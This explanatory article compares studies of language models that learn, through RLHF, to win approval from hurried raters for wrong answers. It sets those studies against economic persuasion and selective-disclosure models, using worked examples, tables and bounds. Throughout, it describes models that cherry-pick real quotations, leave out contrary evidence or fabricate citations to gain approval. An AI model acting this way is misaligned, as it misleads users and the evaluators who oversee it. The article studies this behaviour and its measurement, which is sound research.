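# How well findings of cherry-picking after RLHF match the predictions of persuasion models

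## What is being compared when RLHF results are set against persuasion models?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Persuasion models, which come from economics, describe a party who gains from a particular decision and chooses what information the decision-maker sees. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that people with a few minutes per answer approved wrong answers more often after RLHF than before it, and that some of those answers came with selectively quoted evidence. This looks much like the behavior that persuasion models describe. Testing the resemblance quantitatively requires first deciding which part of the training process corresponds to which part of the economic model.

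### How RLHF works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions, usually by having it imitate good examples. They then collect human judgments, often by showing a person two outputs for the same prompt and asking which is better, and train a separate reward model to predict those judgments. In the last step, the language model generates many outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing an output given a prompt. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that developers usually include a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, which limits how much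 the policy can change to raise its score.

According to the same textbook, developers of production systems rarely run these steps just once. They keep updating the preference data and reward models, and they sometimes use a language model as the judge instead of a person. RLHF is also now only one component of what developers call post-training, which, as Lambert describes it, includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable results. We can therefore learn little about RLHF in particular from a commercial chatbot that misleads people, and more from an experiment that compares the same model before and after RLHF.

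### Why approval can part from correctness

Wen and colleagues separate three scores that an output can receive. The first is its actual correctness, which experts can establish without a time limit, but this is too expensive for large-scale training. The second is the rating an individual gives under time pressure. The third is the reward model's score, the only one the training algorithm uses. A reward model that imitates hurried raters will tend to reproduce their mistakes, such as favouring assertive or long-winded answers. Training then pushes the policy towards high-scoring outputs, including those that exploit these mistakes.

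Raters in the question-answering part of the 2024 experiment had three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of the average text at normal speed. The texts came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset built from long stories and articles. They average 5,159 tokens (words and fragments of words), or about 3,900 words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and put average silent reading speed in English at 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. At those speeds, a reader needs about a quarter of an hour for the whole text and gets through 700 to 800 words in three minutes. The raters also had to read the question and the model's argument in that time.

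Pang and colleagues had already measured how skimming affects accuracy on these texts. They gave five people 40 seconds with the text, plus five more to choose among four answers, and on half of the questions most of the five chose wrongly. When three other readers had no time limit, their majority vote was right 93.5% of the time. This gap overstates how much limited reading time would hurt raters, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that skimmers got wrong, and the raters had three minutes rather than 45 seconds. Still, a rater who can read only a fifth of a text depends heavily on the passages that the argument quotes.

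### Cherry-picking and fabrication

An invented example shows two ways a quotation can mislead. A 4,000-word story follows a ferry pilot, Ines, who sells her boat. The question is whether she sells it (A) to pay for her father's medical treatment or (B) because a storm has left her afraid to pilot it. The correct answer is A. Of the ten relevant sentences in the story, eight concern her father's bills and two describe her hands shaking at the wheel.

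An output that supports B by quoting the two sentences about shaking hands, without mentioning the other eight, is cherry-picking, because the evidence is real but unrepresentative. Quoting Ines as swearing never to sail again, when the story contains no such line, is fabrication. A rater can expose the invented line in seconds by searching the text for it, but the same search would find the cherry-picked sentences. To catch the cherry-picking, the rater has to read enough of the story to come across some of the eight sentences the output left out.

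Developers have run into this asymmetry. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built GopherCite, a question-answering system with an automatic check that every quotation appears word for word in its source. They listed cherry-picked quotations among the problems that the check does not solve. They pointed out that citing a study can seem convincing to someone who does not know that several other studies failed to replicate it.

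*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses slightly different categories, sorting misleading outputs into fabrication, omission (leaving out relevant truths) and pragmatic distortion (true statements that mislead through framing or selective emphasis). Cherry-picking, as used here, spans omission and pragmatic distortion. Of the 50 benchmarks surveyed, all test for fabrication, nine test for omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion. Evidence about invented material is therefore much easier to find than evidence about selective use of real material, and it is tempting to use the first in place of the second.

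Fabricated evidence, whatever its cause, bears only loosely on the economic models of persuasion, which mostly assume that the evidence is genuine. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked 900 questions of openly available language models at different stages of training. Fabrication of citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it, and asking for sources increased it sharply in the post-trained models. This pattern is consistent with training on approval, because a fake citation looks as good as a real one to a rater who does not check. Naboulsi does not conclude that the reward is responsible, since plain instruction-following could produce the same numbers.

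### Who is the sender and who is the receiver?

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces the best-known persuasion model with a courtroom example. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3, and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor decides what kind of investigation to run (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) and must then report the outcome honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Even so, the prosecutor can design it so that the judge convicts more defendants than are guilty.

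The vocabulary carries over to RLHF as follows.

| Term | In the courtroom | In RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The prosecutor | The policy |
| Receiver | The judge | The rater |
| Prior | Probability of guilt before the investigation (0.3) | The rater's probability that an answer is correct before seeing the argument for it |
| Signal | The investigation, as a rule linking the truth to what the judge hears | The policy's pattern of arguments and quotations for correct and for wrong answers |
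| Posterior | Probability of guilt after the report | The rater's probability after seeing the argument |
| Approval threshold | The lowest probability at which the judge convicts (0.5) | The lowest probability at which the rater approves |

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for using evidence to update a prior to a posterior. Suppose a rater starts with a 50% probability that an answer is correct, and the policy can find a strong-looking quotation for 80 of every 100 correct answers but only 40 of every 100 wrong ones. On seeing such a quotation, the rater should move to 80/(80 + 40), or about 67%, and approve. Now suppose training improves the policy until it can find such quotations for 80 of every 100 wrong answers too. The quotation no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the correct posterior is 50% again, but a rater who hasn't noticed the change will keep approving.

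The judge's threshold in the courtroom example has a fairly direct counterpart in the 2024 experiment. Wen and colleagues asked raters for their confidence that an output was correct, on a scale of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and counted anything above 50% as approval. On the reading questions they paid $3 for a correct evaluation and $1.50 for either kind of error, so a rater who wanted the money had reason to approve whenever the output was more likely than not to be correct. The thresholds differ slightly at the boundary, since the judge convicts at exactly 0.5 but a rater at exactly 50% counts as not approving. Wen and colleagues also warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities, because they set the payments to discourage raters from choosing 50%.

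*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) already treats an AI agent as the sender and its human user as the receiver. It uses such a model to isolate how incentives affect the information that gets through, which observing the behaviour of particular systems cannot do in general. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) makes the stronger claim that RLHF is the process that shapes a model's words into a persuasive signal. Neither use requires the policy to intend anything, because training makes persuasive outputs more common if they score well.

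The correspondence is looser than it looks in the table. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the receiver knows how the sender generates the evidence, but raters in the 2024 experiment did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Kamenica and Gentzkow also rule out hiding a known result, which cherry-picking appears to do. Cherry-picking fits their model only if one treats the policy's general habit of quoting as the "investigation" and assumes that the rater understands that habit. Other economic models may fit better. Frechette (2017) classifies the main ones by whether the receiver can verify a message and whether the sender must commit to a reporting rule in advance. In the disclosure models of the early 1980s, messages are verifiable and the sender makes no commitment, which is closer to a policy that quotes real sentences selectively.

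The policy may also be mistaken. A prosecutor who has the full report knows what it contains, but a small language model may pick answer B because it misjudged the question, and then generate a fluent defence of B. The rater's error looks the same in the data whether the model was mistaken or withheld evidence against B.

During training, the receiver is usually a reward model standing in for the human rater. The policy therefore adapts to the reward model's weaknesses, and human raters see its outputs only when experimenters test it. Persuading people is a by-product that appears only to the extent that the same things mislead both people and the reward model. A persuasion model with a single receiver does not distinguish between the two. If the human results are weaker than such a model predicts, the difference between reward model and rater could be the reason, and the theory of persuasion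 might still be right about the reward model.

### Four rates on a hundred answers

Suppose that a policy answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and a rater judges every answer.

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Answer is wrong | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The approval rate is the share of all answers that the rater approves, here 64%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater approves: 16 of 40, or 40%. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the rater rejects: 12 of 60, or 20%. The evaluation error rate counts both kinds of mistake against all the answers: 28 of 100, or 28%. If *c* is the share of answers that are correct, two identities tie the rates together:

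approval rate = *c* × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − *c*) × false positive rate

evaluation error rate = *c* × false negative rate + (1 − *c*) × false positive rate

The approval rate alone is a poor guide to whether training has made a model misleading, because the rater's judgment can improve or worsen with the same approval and correctness rates. Suppose a policy still answers 60 of 100 questions correctly after RLHF, while approval rises from 64% to 74%. If the ten new approvals all go to correct answers, the evaluation error rate falls to 18%. If they all go to wrong answers, the false positive rate rises to 65% and the evaluation error rate rises to 38%.

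In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so that the comparison would cover the same questions. This differs from the table's definition, so their rate can't be substituted directly into the identities above. Their list of measures also leaves out the false negative rate, which a persuasion model also predicts.

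### What would count as a match

The least demanding test of a persuasion model is whether it correctly predicts the direction of change. If it implies that approval and false positives rise when the sender gets better at choosing evidence, both should rise in the data. Passing this test is only weak evidence for the persuasion model, because other explanations predict the same result. For example, a language model that had only learned to write more clearly and confidently would also win more approval for its wrong answers.

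Matching the size of an effect is harder. Once the prior and the threshold are fixed, the courtroom model predicts an exact approval rate, which an experiment can contradict. But raters' priors are rarely measured, and an analyst who chooses the prior after seeing the results can often find one that fits. Such a fit is weak evidence. Agreement on size is much stronger evidence when the prior comes from an independent source, such as what raters believed before they read any argument.

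A third standard is whether the rates change as predicted when conditions change. Economists call such predictions comparative statics and use them to test models of communication in the laboratory. In the experiment that Frechette describes, a sender commits to a rule for reporting the colour of a ball, then learns the colour and may secretly revise the message. The receiver gets the committed message with a known probability, which the experimenters can vary to see whether behaviour shifts in the predicted direction. For RLHF, the obvious condition to vary is the rater's time. If cherry-picking works because people read only a fifth of a text, then letting them read half of it should lower the false positive rate, and a persuasion model ought to predict by roughly how much. Not knowing the prior also matters less in this test, because a wrong guess about it can make the predicted level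 of approval wrong without changing the predicted direction of the shift.

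## What does the basic persuasion model predict about approval and errors?

The courtroom example is one case of Kamenica and Gentzkow's general model. The sender first chooses a rule that links the truth to messages. The receiver sees the rule, then gets the message it produces, updates its probabilities, and takes the action that now looks better. When approving and rejecting look equally good, the model assumes the receiver approves.

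The sender cannot revise the rule after learning the truth. Without this commitment, the messages would carry no information, because a prosecutor who could announce guilt at will would announce it for every defendant, and the judge would stop listening. Economists call communication without commitment cheap talk. *The Compliance Gap* argues that the persuasion model fits text from RLHF-trained models better than cheap talk does. A trained policy has something like commitment, since its weights fix how often it produces a convincing case for a wrong answer.

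### The sender's best rule

Let *m* be the prior, which in this model is also the true share of correct answers, and let *t* be the approval threshold. Suppose first that *m* is below *t*, so that a rater who hears nothing rejects. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender needs only as many messages as there are actions, which here means two. Call them a strong case and a weak case. The policy makes a strong case for a share *a* of its correct answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. After a strong case, the rater's probability that the answer is correct is

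posterior = *ma* / (*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*)

and if this reaches *t*, the rater approves every answer with a strong case:

approval rate = *ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*

Raising *a* increases both quantities, so the sender makes a strong case for every correct answer (*a* = 1). Raising *b* also increases approval, but it lowers the posterior. The sender therefore raises *b* until the posterior has fallen exactly to *t*, which happens at

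*b* = *m*(1 − *t*) / ((1 − *m*)*t*)

Substituting this into the approval rate gives *m*/*t*, the highest rate any rule can achieve. A Bayesian's posteriors must average to the prior, so if the rater approves a share *A* of answers, each at a probability of at least *t*, then *A* × *t* cannot exceed *m*.

With the prosecutor's prior of 0.3 and the judge's threshold of 0.5, *b* is 3/7 and the conviction rate is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The following are the outcomes for 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty, under three kinds of investigation.

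| | Reveals nothing | Reveals everything | Prosecutor's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convictions | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Innocent defendants convicted (of 70) | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Guilty defendants acquitted (of 30) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong verdicts | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent. She never acquits a guilty defendant, because the prosecutor has no reason to let one look innocent. Her false positive rate is 3/7, or about 43%. Her overall error rate is 30%, the same as if she acquitted everyone without a trial, so the investigation replaces wrongful acquittals with an equal number of wrongful convictions.

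Prosecutors can also leave things out, as can a policy that chooses which sentences to quote. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes stay the same if the sender may withhold results, as long as every claim is verifiable and the receiver knows which investigation the sender ran. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who can secretly run more tests after the announced one and disclose only the favourable results. The receiver's suspicion can then hurt the sender, but only if a further favourable result could still have led the receiver to an action the sender prefers. It doesn't hurt the prosecutor, because the judge already convicts at a probability of 0.5, and at zero no genuine evidence of guilt exists. Suspicion can hurt the sender when the scale of actions is finer, because a receiver who takes a middling action at 0.5 has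 reason to wonder why the sender has not produced proof.

### When the rater already leans towards approval

If the prior is at or above the threshold, the rater approves without hearing anything, and the sender can only lose by being informative. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, note that revealing nothing is then optimal for the sender however much commitment it has. The predicted approval rate is 100%, and so is the false positive rate. With a threshold of 0.5, the predictions run like this:

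| Prior | Approval rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | Evaluation error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 11% | 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 60% | 43% | 0% | 30% |
| 40% | 80% | 67% | 0% | 40% |
| 45% | 90% | 82% | 0% | 45% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 30% |

The false positive rate rises steeply with the prior, because a policy that the rater expects to be right more often can get more wrong answers approved before the rater loses confidence in strong cases. A modest error in estimating the prior, such as 40% instead of 50%, therefore lowers the predicted false positive rate by a third.

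Real raters probably won't approve everything. The most likely reason is that they read some of the text themselves, which Kamenica and Gentzkow allow for in an extension where the receiver has private information. The sender then doesn't know exactly what a given receiver believes, so the model's predictions are less sharp.

Suppose that half of a policy's answers are correct and the approval threshold is 0.5. Each rater skims the text and forms an impression that is right 80% of the time, whether the answer is correct or wrong. Raters who see no argument follow their impression, so they approve half of all answers and misjudge 20% of all answers. With these raters, the sender's best rule is to make a strong case for 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. After a strong case, every rater approves. Even raters with an unfavourable impression do so, because the strong case offsets their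 impression and leaves the probability that the answer is correct at exactly 0.5. After a weak case, only raters with a favourable impression approve.

| | Raters see no argument | Sender's best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 50% | 66% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 36% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 4% |
| Evaluation error rate | 20% | 20% |

This looks much more like data an experiment might produce, because approval is well below 100% and a few false negatives remain. The error rate is still no better than the raters would have achieved alone. The quality of their impressions will depend on how long they have to read.

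### What training should change

A policy already argues for its answers before RLHF, so the predicted change depends on how informative those arguments were. Suppose a policy is right on 40 of 100 questions both before and after training, and the rater has a threshold of 0.5 and no private information. Before training, the policy makes a strong case for 70% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. After training, it follows the sender's best rule.

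| | Rater ignores the policy's case | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 20% | 67% |
| False negative rate | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Evaluation error rate | 40% | 24% | 40% |

The model predicts that approval and false positives rise and false negatives disappear. The evaluation error rate also rises, from 24% to 40%, even though this rater is perfectly rational. A higher error rate after RLHF is therefore compatible with the model. The model rules out an error rate above 40%, because the rater could get 40% by rejecting everything unread.

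Training may also fail to reach the sender's best rule, particularly when developers penalise drift from a reference model. In that case *m*/*t* is an upper bound on approval rather than a prediction. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication with a Bayesian receiver gives the sender a larger gain, so the bound holds even if a policy cannot commit to anything.

The model can also be tested without estimating the prior. A Bayesian rater approves an answer only when the probability that it is correct is at least *t*, so at least a share *t* of all approved answers should be correct. If the threshold is 0.5 and raters approve more wrong answers than correct ones over a representative set of questions, they must have misjudged either how often the policy is right or how it argues.

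RLHF with a fixed reward model makes such a failure easier than the persuasion model suggests. The sender in the last table makes a strong case for only two thirds of the wrong answers, because one more would lead the rater to reject every strong case. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) makes the related point that the prosecutor values being able to commit to a rule like this, which reports guilt for only some of the innocent. But a reward model with fixed parameters gives a strong case the same score however many wrong answers come with one, so the reward gives no incentive to stop at the Bayesian limit. New human judgments could provide that incentive if the raters had learned to distrust strong cases.

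Some evidence shows that reinforcement learning makes a language model more persuasive in this kind of setting. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used it to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as the sender. The receiver was a second language model with fixed parameters, and the reward grew as the receiver's stance moved towards a target claim. The trained sender was substantially more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to other receiver models. This supports the prediction about approval. It does not test the predictions about errors, because the claims came from debate datasets and the reward did not depend on whether they were true.

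Fréchette and colleagues had students play 25 rounds of a coloured-ball version of the prosecutor's problem, as senders and receivers. One ball in three was red. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender's best rule is to report red for every red ball and for half of the blue ones, which should lead the receiver to guess red two times in three. The students' behaviour mostly matched the direction of the predictions. In the version where an announced rule had an 80% chance of applying, for example, senders announced fairly informative rules, then often switched to reporting red once they learned the ball was blue.

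The theory was less accurate about how much information senders conveyed. It predicts that, with full commitment, senders who are free to misreport the colour convey as much information as senders who can only conceal it, but in the experiment they conveyed less. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to senders who behaved as if they had no commitment. The theory made this error even though receivers knew the prior and the announced rule, so a similar error in RLHF data, where raters know neither, would be weak evidence against the persuasion account.

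### Why a Bayesian rater does no worse than by ignoring the message

The limit on errors follows from an older theorem that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Someone who looks can pick the best action for each possible result, and can always still take the action they would have chosen without looking. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the theorem from the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof back to work by Hosiasson and Frank Ramsey around 1930.

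The sender's best rule gives the rater the lowest payoff this theorem allows. The rater is exactly indifferent between approving and rejecting after seeing a strong case, and rejects a weak one, as they would have done anyway. *Frequentist Persuasion* (Sood and Best, 2025) describes this as the sender extracting the full surplus.

The theorem sets a lower bound on the rater's expected payoff, which is equivalent to an upper bound on the error rate only when both kinds of error reduce the payoff equally. A threshold of 0.75 means that a wrong approval reduces the payoff three times as much as a wrong rejection. With a prior of 0.3, the sender's best rule then produces 10 wrong approvals per 100 answers and no wrong rejections, while rejecting everything produces 30 wrong rejections. The total loss is the same in both cases. With a threshold of 0.4, the sender's best rule raises errors from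 30 to 45 per 100, but the total loss is again unchanged. On the reading questions in the 2024 experiment, Wen and colleagues paid the same for either kind of error, so the error rate is the right quantity to compare with the bound.

The protection also holds only on average, so it does nothing for the 30 innocent defendants whom the judge convicts. It requires the rater to have an accurate prior and to know how the sender produces its messages. A rater who thinks a policy is usually right when it is usually wrong can do worse by approving than by rejecting everything. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) calls readers who know how the messages are produced "sophisticated" and those who take selected facts at face value "naive", and the theorem's guarantee does not cover naive readers. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically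 harms receivers, limited rationality may be the reason.

A rater who has to learn the rule from experience is like the receiver in Sood and Best's model, who sees a limited number of past messages, each with the truth, and trusts a message if it was right often enough in that record. In the basic model, the prosecutor's best rule makes a report of guilt correct exactly half the time. In a large random record, the observed accuracy would fall below one half about half the time, and the judge would then disbelieve the prosecutor. The prosecutor does better by reporting fewer innocent defendants as guilty, which keeps a margin of safety. Receivers can therefore gain from having only a limited record, but as the record grows without limit, the margin shrinks and their payoff falls to what they would get by ignoring the message.

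For RLHF, this would require raters to get regular feedback on which approved answers were wrong. Training would also have to respond to the raters' resulting loss of trust.

### How much can a receiver gain from a misaligned AI sender?

The prosecutor's judge gains nothing from the investigation, but she decides only one question at a time. Yachbes and Tardos ask how much better a receiver could do when one message bears on several questions. In their model, the truth is a string of *n* bits, each 0 or 1. The string can represent an answer with *n* claims, where a 1 means the claim is true. A human receiver earns a point for each bit guessed correctly, and an AI sender earns a point for each bit the receiver guesses to be 1. The sender sees the whole string and commits to a rule for choosing its message, which the receiver knows.

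Let *R*₀ be the number of bits that the receiver expects to guess correctly from the prior alone. When several rules are equally good for the sender, Yachbes and Tardos take the one that is best for the receiver. They prove that even then, the receiver's expected score is at most (*n* + *R*₀)/2, halfway between the prior-only score and a perfect one. For example, a receiver who expects to get 6 of 10 bits right without the sender's message can expect at most 8 with it. Since the prior alone gives at least half the bits on average, the expected score with the message is at most 3/2 of the prior-only score.

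The proof starts with the bits that are really 0, each of which gives a point to the receiver if she guesses 0 and to the sender if she guesses 1. The receiver therefore loses a point for every point the sender gains beyond its payoff under full honesty. Yachbes and Tardos then construct a rule in which the sender draws a decoy string at random from the prior and shows it alongside the true string, without revealing which is which. The receiver finds each string equally likely to be the true one, so wherever either has a 1, the true bit is 1 with probability at least one half, and she can guess 1. This gets the sender at least halfway from its payoff under honesty to the most it could get by persuading on each bit separately. The sender's best rule must do at least as well, so the receiver falls short of a perfect score by at least half the gap between those two payoffs.

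The bound limits how much the receiver can benefit, but the receiver may not benefit at all. If the bits are statistically independent, the sender can apply the prosecutor's rule to each one and the receiver gains nothing. This includes the case of a single bit, such as when a rater approves or rejects one answer. The receiver can gain only when the bits are correlated, because a message that leaves one bit uncertain may then have to reveal another. In a six-bit example that Yachbes and Tardos construct, one of the sender's messages leaves two bits uncertain and reveals the other four. The receiver's expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of about 1.26. The largest possible ratio is between that and 1.5, and Yachbes and Tardos do not determine its exact value.

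## How should people discount hand-picked evidence, and how well do they do it?

The prosecutor in the basic model designs an investigation before anyone knows what it will find. A policy that answers questions about a story has less freedom, because it can only choose which existing sentences to quote. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a sender in this position. In such a model, a genuine quotation that looks just as good can be much weaker evidence if the sender had more quotations to choose from.

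### Showing the best K of N signals

In Milgrom's model, the sender is a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more a customer buys. He may report or conceal any piece but cannot misreport it, for example because the customer can ask for a demonstration. The customer doesn't know the product's quality and wants to buy more if the quality is high.

Suppose first that the customer can take in all N pieces and can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom proves that the salesman then reveals everything relevant. Imagine that every salesman whose product scores below 7 out of 10 keeps quiet about the score. Customers would treat a silent salesman's product as typical of that group, perhaps a 4, so a salesman with a 6 would sell more by reporting it. Once he does, the average among the silent salesmen falls, and a salesman with a 5 has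 more reason to speak up too. This continues until only the salesmen with the worst products stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. It depends on customers assuming that a salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

Now suppose the customer can take in only K of the N pieces of data. Leaving data out no longer proves anything, because even a salesman with an excellent product has to omit N − K pieces. Milgrom shows that there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own) in which the salesman always reports the K most favourable pieces. The customer believes what he reports and infers that every unreported piece is no better than the worst reported one. If the salesman reports fewer than K pieces, the customer assumes the missing ones are as bad as possible, so the salesman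 has no reason to report fewer.

Here, one signal is "more favourable" than another if it leads to a higher opinion of the product whatever the customer believed beforehand. Milgrom proves that this is equivalent to having a higher likelihood ratio, which is the signal's probability when quality is high divided by its probability when quality is low. The salesman can therefore rank his evidence without knowing the customer's prior, whereas the prosecutor's best rule depends on both the judge's prior and her threshold. Almost any set of raters could teach a policy to quote the most supportive passages, but the prosecutor's rule would need recalculating for each set.

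In the story about the ferry pilot, N is ten, the number of relevant sentences, and K is two, the number that the output quotes. The model fits this case imperfectly because it treats signals as independent draws given the truth, while sentences in a story depend on each other.

### What a good signal is worth

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested a version of Milgrom's model in the laboratory, and their set-up makes a convenient example. An urn is red or yellow with equal probability. It contains balls marked with letters, in these proportions:

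| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

A red urn stands for a correct answer and a yellow urn for a wrong one. The sender draws N balls, putting each back before drawing the next, and may show one of them (K = 1). The sender wants the receiver to think the urn is red. An A is the best ball to show, because it is 4.5 times as likely to come from a red urn as from a yellow one.

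If the sender draws only one ball and it is an A, a Bayesian receiver's probability of red rises from 0.5 to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82

If the sender draws ten balls, the receiver will see an A unless all ten draws missed. For a red urn the chance of at least one A is 1 − 0.55¹⁰, or 99.7%. For a yellow urn it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%. The correct posterior is now

0.997 / (0.997 + 0.651) = 0.605

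With fifty draws, nearly every yellow urn also yields an A, so the posterior falls to 0.501. The ball is still a real draw from the urn, but the receiver learns almost nothing from it.

A face-value receiver treats the ball as if the sender had drawn it at random, so its estimate stays at 0.82 for every N. The table compares the two kinds of receiver as raters who approve an answer if they think its probability of being correct is at least 0.7.

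| | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that come with an A | 45% | 91% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Wrong answers that come with an A | 10% | 34% | 65% | 99.5% |
| Bayesian rater's probability after an A | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.605 | 0.501 |
| Face-value rater's probability after an A | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian rater's approval rate | 27.5% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Face-value rater's approval rate | 27.5% | 63% | 82% | 99.7% |

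Mild selection raises both raters' approval rates, but heavy selection raises the face-value rater's and lowers the Bayesian's. After discounting an A picked from four draws, the Bayesian's posterior is still above the threshold. At five draws it falls to 0.699, below the threshold, and the Bayesian goes from approving most answers to approving none. The face-value rater still approves every answer that comes with an A, so this rater's false positive rate, shown in the second row of the table, rises from 10% to nearly 100% with more draws.

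The result also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a Bayesian always approves after seeing an A, because the posterior falls toward 0.5 as N grows but stays above it. The Bayesian's approval rate therefore rises with N, from 50% at one draw to 82% at ten and 99.7% at fifty, and the false positive rate rises from 30% to 65% and 99.5%. As in the basic model, more approval of wrong answers is not enough to show that raters are naive.

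By comparison, for a sender who can commit, the basic model predicts an approval rate of 0.5/0.7, or 71%, when the prior is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7. The sender makes a strong case for every correct answer and for 43% of the wrong ones. A sender with ten balls would like to do the same by showing an A for only 43% of yellow urns. But without commitment, this sender can show an A every time one turns up, and a Bayesian rater knows it, so the approval rate is zero. The sender avoids this outcome if it can commit or if raters take evidence at face value.

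Showing more of the evidence restores much of its value. A Bayesian who sees a single A picked from ten draws reaches a belief of 0.605, while one who sees three As picked from ten reaches 0.93, close to the 0.99 reached when all three of three draws are As. If the three As are picked from fifty draws, the belief is only 0.53. How much the receiver should discount depends mainly on how large N, the number of draws, is relative to K, the number shown.

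### When selection helps the receiver

Letting the sender choose evidence can also make it more informative. In the urn example with a threshold of 0.5, a Bayesian rater misjudges 30% of answers when the sender draws one ball and 22% when the sender picks the best of four. But the error rate rises to 33% with the best of ten and almost 50% with the best of fifty.

Farina and colleagues explain this pattern by two opposing effects. As N grows, senders with a yellow urn find an A more often, so an A does less to distinguish them from senders with a red urn. Meanwhile, the probability of a red urn after a poor signal falls. It is 0.56 after a B from a single draw but 0.17 when the B is the best of four draws, because a red urn would probably have produced an A. At moderate values of N, the second effect can outweigh the first.

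Fishman and Hagerty (1990) studied a sender who shows one signal with two possible values. They found that the amount a receiver learns need not fall steadily as N rises, and gave conditions under which the information eventually disappears. Farina and colleagues extend this result, proving that for any fixed K the information always eventually disappears if the signals take a finite number of values, each possible in every state.

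A continuous scale can give the opposite result. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) identified conditions on the extreme end of the distribution under which the receiver learns more with every increase in N. With four letters, senders of both kinds eventually reach the same top grade, but on a scale without a top grade, the best of a large sample can still differ between good and bad states. Quotations could behave either way. If a hurried rater sorts them only into "supports the answer" and "does not", the top grade is easy to reach, and selection will soon make the quotations useless. A rater who notices finer differences in strength could keep learning from them for longer.

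*Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2022) compares a seller who reports one of two product attributes at random with a seller who reports whichever one the customer will like more. For a broad class of distributions, customers who expect this selection make better decisions with it than with random reporting. Customers who don't expect it can also benefit, if the wrong rejections they avoid would have done more harm than the wrong acceptances they add.

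The urn example can produce such a gain. A face-value rater with a threshold of 0.7 wrongly rejects 55% of red urns when the sender draws one ball, but only 30% when the sender shows the better of two. Wrong approvals of yellow urns rise from 10% to 19%. The threshold implies that a wrong approval is 7/3 as bad as a wrong rejection, so the rater's total loss falls by about 5%. But when the sender shows the best of ten, the loss is almost twice what it was with one draw, and about 50% higher than if the rater had rejected every urn without looking at the ball.

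### What if the receiver doesn't know how much the sender searched?

The formula for discounting requires knowing N, but a rater who sees two quotations usually doesn't know whether the policy had three supportive passages to choose from or thirty. Milgrom suggested treating N as a random number that the customer cannot verify, but did not pursue the idea. Farina and colleagues show that their main predictions still hold under this assumption in a simple version of their model with two states, two signal values and K = 1.

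In the model of Dai and colleagues, the sender may run secret tests after the public one. Suspicion about missing results can hurt the sender only when the receiver is unsure how many secret tests the sender could have run. If the receiver knows the maximum, the sender can prove that nothing is missing by running that many uninformative tests and disclosing every result, so the inability to commit makes no difference.

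In one of their examples, a receiver takes action 0, 2 or 3, which can be read as units bought. The receiver buys nothing if the probability that the product is good is below 1/3, three units if it is above 2/3, and two units in between. If the prior is 0.2, a sender with full commitment would design a test that leaves the receiver believing this probability is exactly 1/3 in 60% of cases and zero in the rest. Average sales would be 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 units.

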